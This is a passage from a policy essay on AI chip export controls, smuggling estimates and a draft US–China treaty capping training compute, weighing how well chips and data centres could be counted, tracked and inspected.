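Countries that host data centres also face a threat, because Washington may restrict imports from any country that tolerates evasion (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This resembles the ozone treaty's trade bans, except that the host countries never agreed to the limit. They also have a lot to lose from enforcing it. Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit (£71.5 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021 (IBTimes UK, *China Threatens Retaliation*). Even so, its trade minister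 said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*).

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If their owners could pool them, 660,000 H100-equivalents could run about 23 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each lasting 100 days. But many sellers deal in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time.

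Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though they explicitly traced only $510 million of it to China in the indictment. Epoch AI then assumed that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. Dividing 300,000 by a quarter would give 1.2 million, but some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Discounting for both possibilities lowers the estimate to about 530,000.

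The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sells, and gives about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. The share of smuggling that is discovered could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Customs records are another way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, concluded from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes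 had probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly.

### Rented and home-made chips

Remote rental could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Institute for Progress figures cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These figures reflect the situation before the November rule. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, so rented compute is additional to it.

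Chinese factories supply much less AI compute than either country's rhetoric suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1% by 2028. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold each year, the recent rate for the industry, Huawei could fall from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's output even while producing 50% more in 2028 than in 2026.

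For a time, Huawei relied on a stock of unpackaged processors made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, but forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have enough capacity to replace it by then. SMIC's advanced factories were to process 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 of those. That leaves memory as the main shortage, because without HBM Huawei can't turn many of SMIC's processors into useful AI chips.

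### Fewer chips and slightly later models

The controls have probably reduced China's compute. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States. Some smuggled chips have sold for about twice their original price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get enough chips legally. But even without the controls, China's six leading AI companies would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals, because they earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

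The effect on models is smaller and harder to measure. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a country that lost half its compute would do research at 71% of its former speed, so 12 months of progress would take 17. If the November rule ended all rental and cut China's compute by a quarter, research would slow by about 13%. Chinese companies can also make up some of the loss by learning from American models. A shortage of chips may hurt them more when they try to serve many customers, since each request uses compute.

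Whether good Chinese models prove that the controls have failed, as critics claim, depends on which chips the developers used. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. If he is right, those models show that Chinese developers can get around the controls, but are little evidence of what the developers could do with Chinese chips.

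Supporters of the controls want to preserve the American lead for as long as possible. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the November rule closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Nvidia had an obvious interest in those sales, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because Chinese developers who use American chips write software for them and give Chinese chipmakers less business.

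China's government calls the November rule "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan testified to Congress that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in chips and concentrating on efficient models, partly because its companies lack compute.

China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, so the controls did not create its ambition to make its own chips, but they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy elsewhere. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington had allowed sales again, which suggests that this effect is hard to reverse. So far, though, the controls have increased Chinese demand for domestic chips more than they have helped create a supply that could replace Nvidia's.

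### Refusing chips or supplying them on conditions

Suppliers could also sell chips to a country that accepts monitoring. The buyer would get more compute than under a ban, and the suppliers would know where the chips were and perhaps what they were used for. If the buyer broke the rules, the suppliers could stop selling.

The United States has tried parts of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a programme to supply data centres that the government had approved. Later conditions, reproduced on the trade regulation site CustomsMobile, barred approved companies from some advanced AI training without permission. Certain companies could place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside a list of allies. But the government never enforced the wider system of rules that included these limits, and it abolished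 the programme in November 2026. The terms for H200 sales mainly cover which chips China may buy and who may have them, and set no limit on training.

Whether conditional supply keeps a country from building its own chip industry depends on how long the country expects the supply to last. Suppose a domestic industry costs 3 units a year to maintain and is worth 4 a year if foreign supply is cut off, but nothing while better foreign chips are available. Maintaining it is then worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off is above three-quarters. A ban makes the cut-off certain, so the country builds. Reliable supply removes the reason to build, but once the country's own chips improve enough that the industry would be worth 9 a year in a cut-off, any chance above one in three is enough. After four years of changing American rules, Chinese planners would have good reason to put the chance higher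 than that.

Conditional supply, unlike a ban, also gives the buyer chips it can use to break the agreement. A buyer that has received 29,000 H100s can expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, long before it would miss the next delivery. The threat to stop selling works only if the buyer needs new chips more than it wants that one model. Chips that block forbidden training jobs, like those Aarne and Petrie propose, would make conditional sales much safer.

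### When suppliers can stand in for everyone else

Supplier control is much better at preserving a lead than at enforcing a fixed cap. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so a country cut off from new chips soon falls behind even if it keeps every chip it has. But it can still use those chips to exceed a fixed cap. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost 70 times what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days requires, so a ban on future sales could not keep China under a 10²⁶ FLOP cap without its consent.

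The suppliers could limit most other countries more effectively. Few have the money and engineers to build a whole chip industry, and lacking even one technology, such as EUV or HBM, would hold them back for years. If China joined an agreement and controlled its own chip exports, six governments (China and the five supplying ones) could limit how fast everyone else's compute grew, without needing signatures from the dozens of countries that might otherwise have built large clusters one day.

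Countries other than the United States and China would still have the chips they already own. They have received about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022. If that share applied to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025, they would have about 3.6 million. American companies run some of those chips, and the US government could order them to limit their use. Limiting the rest would require host governments to find the chips and let inspectors see them.

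A small excluded country that can't make chips would probably accept inspections in return for a steady supply, since it would otherwise have almost none. A large country that expects permanent exclusion has a strong incentive to spend whatever it takes to make its own, and if it succeeds, it can also sell them to other excluded countries. The suppliers would then need its cooperation, but it would no longer need the chips they could have offered in exchange.

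## A worldwide limit on training compute

Chip suppliers can slow a country down, but they can't stop it from using the chips it already has. A worldwide training cap therefore needs inspectors wherever there are many chips. Scher and colleagues have drafted a fifteen-article treaty to create such a system. They want to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) until researchers know how to control it. They believe that building it any sooner, even once, could kill everyone, so a single serious violation would defeat the treaty, as in the game in which every player has to hold back.

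### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. They would appoint the head of its technical body and set and fund the budget, and they could amend the treaty without other members' consent. The council could admit more countries later, but Scher and colleagues start with two members so that the council can change the rules quickly.

Because the council decides by consensus, its two member governments must both approve every surprise inspection and every declaration that a member is in violation. This is a serious weakness, since either government could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Each government would partly make up for this by running its own checks, using everything the technical body collects, and would presumably treat a refused inspection as a warning.

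Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make signing difficult. Scher and colleagues would model the arrangement on Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

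Every other country would be expected to join. To encourage this, the draft would let members buy AI chips and keep running existing models under supervision, while non-members would normally get no chips. If a country inside or outside the treaty seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

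This changes the free-rider problem, since an outsider would lose its chip supply and might be attacked. But the threat is far more credible against a small state than against a nuclear power. The threat also requires good evidence, and the American accusations over Soviet nuclear tests show how easily a government can mistake measurement error for cheating.

Leaving would be harder than under Finke's treaty. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice instead of four, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that these terms would be difficult to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions, and the United States and China would be no easier to coerce.

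### What members would have to give up

The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though safe projects, such as medical tools or self-driving cars, could get permission to exceed that limit. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only training methods from an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

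Members would also have 120 days to find every pool of more than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller groups of chips might have to move into a monitored building, where their owners would use them remotely. The paper's timetable is slower than the treaty text's. Inspectors would cover pools above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but the rest could take two years.

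The most unusual article would require members to prohibit or closely monitor research on better general training methods, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Research for a particular use, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences. A small group working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to spot.

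### Four proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft's limits with those in three other proposals from 2025: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The chip counts below assume a 100-day training run at 40% of peak speed.

| | Scher | Al Ramiah | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
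| Ban on runs above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| H100s needed to reach the ban | 290 | 2,900 | 290,000 | 290,000 |
| Approval or licence needed above | 10²² FLOP | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Monitoring or licence for pools above | 16 H100s | None given | About 100 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

A lower cap leaves more room for error, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, but it is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below the compute used to train many current models because they expect training methods to keep improving. Breaking a cap of 10²⁴ takes 290 chips, which are far harder to detect than the 290,000 needed to break a cap of 10²⁷.

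### Watching, tracking and finding chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: watching the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones.

They think the first task is manageable. Inspectors could work inside the data centre, record it with tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. But members want to keep using their chips, and checking without a shutdown is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review by Samar Ansari, reports that a secure meter inside each chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to spread widely enough. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its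 operations, but they were designed to find faults, and the chip's owner could interfere with them.

Monitoring known chips would also become harder if existing models could do valuable research, because inspectors would have to know what users ask those models to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance AI research. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's models suggests that this may no longer be true.

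The second task relies on there being few chip suppliers. If inspectors couldn't track the chips a factory made, the treaty would require the factory to stop making them.

The third task is the hardest. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but this does not show where the chips are. In a separate project that covered only large sites, Epoch AI located facilities holding about 15% of the chips, or roughly 3 million. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company, 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could carry out about 35 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days, though nobody suggests that one owner has them all.

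Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts, about enough power for 10,000 H100s, but missed every smaller one. Below that size, the equipment looks more like that of an ordinary commercial building, and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The draft treaty allows only 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, so checking 200 doubtful buildings in one country would take ten years.

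The figure of 10,000 is a rough guide. It comes from a single public analysis, in which the program missed only four sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also don't settle how the United States and China would check each other's searches. Those checks matter because a government could be sincere and still miss something, as China's apparently did when foam makers used banned CFC-11.

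Satellites could not enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP limit even on the first day, because 290 H100s are too few for them to find. Inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews and informants. The draft would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and would offer informants and their families asylum. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a site, together they would have a 78% chance. That might be enough to deter a government that weighs the gains from cheating against the consequences of being caught, but if a single successful violation would defeat the treaty, inspectors would need to catch nearly everyone who tries.

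### When fewer chips are enough

Detection also gets harder as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days:

- after one year, 29,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 9,700 H100s could produce an equally capable model
- after two years, 29,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 3,200
- after three years, 29,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 1,100

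The estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but their range ran from 5 to 14 months. That range makes a large difference:

| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Falling threefold a year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
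| 1 | 16,000 | 9,700 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 8,800 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4,900 | 1,100 | 200 |

The number of chips needed would drop below 10,000, where satellite detection becomes unreliable, after 8 to 21 months. A violator willing to train for nine months would need only about 11,000 H100s at the start, so at the threefold rate the number would fall below 10,000 within about a month.

Many more people could then break the rules. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 29,000 would cost around $900 million and 1,100 around $34 million. Few organizations outside the largest companies and governments could spend $900 million on chips, but many universities, mid-sized companies and small states could raise $34 million. The treaty would have to cover all of them, and with more parties, each would have to be more reliable than before for everyone to comply.

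A cap that stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP would also permit more capable models every year. To keep the same level of safety at the threefold rate, members would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years. They would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored pool from 16 H100s to 5, then 2, and then less than one. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and say it would be wrong to try.

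This is their main reason for restricting research. The threefold rate describes a period in which thousands of people were free to look for better methods. If the ban slowed progress to 20% a year, it would take almost six years for the number of H100s needed for the 10²⁶ FLOP run to fall from 29,000 to 10,000. There is no good evidence on how far a ban would slow progress, and a single discovery could make up for years of slower progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would cut the number of H100s needed from 29,000 to about 4,000 with little warning.

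### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, and a later treaty can't recall the copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the proposed limit. On Scher and colleagues' most favourable assumptions, 16 H100s would need about ten years to train such a model from scratch, but their owner can download gpt-oss-120B instead.

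The draft accepts that people will keep using these models and limits only how much further they can train them. At the same optimistic speed, 16 H100s would reach the further-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Inspectors would probably miss a violation that small, and many useful changes take much less compute. The cap can therefore restrict new models much more effectively than those already released.

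Published models also make it harder to cut anyone off. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer to which the start-up Lindy moved its traffic, publishes its models' weights. A government could shut down DeepSeek's own service, but other companies could keep running the published models. Each new release before a treaty takes effect would let violators start from a higher level.

### Training across many sites

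A developer might also evade the limit on pool size by splitting one training run among several smaller sites. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten groups of that size, working together with no loss of speed, would take 73 days. The treaty would count them as one pool, so the run would be illegal, but inspectors would have to look for ten small sites instead of one larger one.

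Real training runs slow down when they are spread across sites, because the chips constantly exchange results and connections between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. Inspectors could use this dependence on fast connections. With 2025 methods, training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so an owner whose chips were linked by slow cables could serve customers but not train. The draft bans research on better methods for training over slow connections, which would make scattered runs practical and weaken this safeguard.

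According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a program that examined power use and network traffic recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. It worked less well when the training was divided among cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Koopmanschap and Barten list training over slow connections among the trends that will make a cap harder to maintain, but they exclude home computers from their analysis. Neither of these 2026 papers shows that anyone has secretly trained a leading model by dividing the work among cloud companies or using slow connections.

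### Battleships and chips

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, objects in *AI Dialogue with China* that AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage limited by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It argues that nobody can measure a model's abilities by counting its parameters, and that a lawful research programme looks the same as an unlawful one.

The naval treaty did set limits that governments could count. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty named the ships each navy had to scrap, and members had to notify one another when they replaced a ship.

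The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but not the number a country could build, so the major navies then competed by building large cruisers up to the permitted size. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their totals of cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. The R Street Institute blames the treaty for leaving the other navies organized around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

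Tonnage was less exact than the objection implies. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers weighed well over 10,000 tons, and other governments could not weigh them. Tonnage also did not measure fighting power, which depended on guns, engines, crews and, increasingly, aircraft as well as size. It was still useful because a country could not have a powerful battle fleet without large ships.

A count of chips is useful in the same way, since it sets an upper limit on what a country could have trained. Suppose inspectors were sure that a country had no more than 1,000 hidden H100s. Even at full 16-bit speed, those chips could perform only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP but not one of 10²⁶. Inspectors could not tell from the count which models the chips had trained or how capable those models were.

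The comparison is weakest on the pace of change, because a limit on chips would need revising far more often than a limit on warships. Naval engineers got more out of each ton between 1922 and 1936, but if the compute needed for a given model fell threefold a year for the same 14 years, the total improvement would be almost five millionfold.

Developers could also do what navies did when they turned to cruisers, and compete in whatever the cap did not limit. They might let existing models work longer on each problem, or build specialized models under the exemptions for medicine and other uses. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body test for such gains and change the rules when it found them. That would be quicker than waiting eight years for another naval conference, but each change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

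### Would governments accept it?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should accept no binding limits on its AI industry. They say such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which would use American restraint to catch up. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, so the two objections are not fully independent.

The word "never" is too strong, since the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors watched. The R Street Institute's better example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then violated by building a huge secret programme. That treaty had no inspections, whereas Scher and colleagues assume from the start that members will distrust one another. But biological laboratories were also small enough to hide, and violations of the draft agreement would likewise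 become easier to hide as they required fewer chips.

McBride and Thierer also doubt that developers would let foreign inspectors examine their models, data and code. Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted outside evaluators since January 2025, which partly answers this objection. But admitting a nonprofit that the company has chosen is very different from showing training code to Chinese officials. To limit the harm from disclosure, the draft would keep the data on site and record who sees it. That might not be enough for a government that regarded its training methods as a military secret because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, the inspection needed to prove compliance can reveal too much.

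McBride and Thierer add that nuclear weapons were easier to control because the parts were scarce and expensive, while the cost of training AI is changing fast. Scher and colleagues largely agree about the trend but conclude that governments should act before cheap chips and better methods make violations too easy to hide. If governments needed another ten years to get ready, McBride and Thierer would probably be right that the limit had become unenforceable. The dispute therefore depends more on how fast chips and methods improve than on whether today's chips can be counted.

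A research ban could also conflict with the US Constitution. McBride and Thierer warn that international limits on AI could restrict protected speech. Scher and colleagues reply that American law has restricted nuclear secrets since 1946, even when private citizens discover them. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question. An AI research ban would also affect many more researchers, and much of their work is already public.

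Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up benefits from better AI and the American lead, and imposing losses on industry. They also accept that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that superintelligence would be worse because one to ten people might end up controlling it. That reply persuades only those who think superintelligence is both near and likely to concentrate power, and it doesn't remove the danger of giving two governments a veto over everyone's advanced computing.

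Their case for a long halt depends on a similar judgment. They consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable and think a five-year pause might be too short to learn how to control superintelligence. They distrust plans to shorten the pause by having AI do the safety research, because the AI would have to be advanced enough to solve the problem and already safe enough to trust. Someone who expects AI to do that research well could accept their estimate of the danger and still prefer a shorter pause.

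They acknowledge that governments aren't ready to sign and propose starting with smaller steps. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. Their officials would then set up secure communications, tell each other about their most dangerous systems and give notice of large training runs. The two governments would negotiate a cap only after these steps. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles one of the early steps, but neither has agreed to declare its data centres or announce its training runs.
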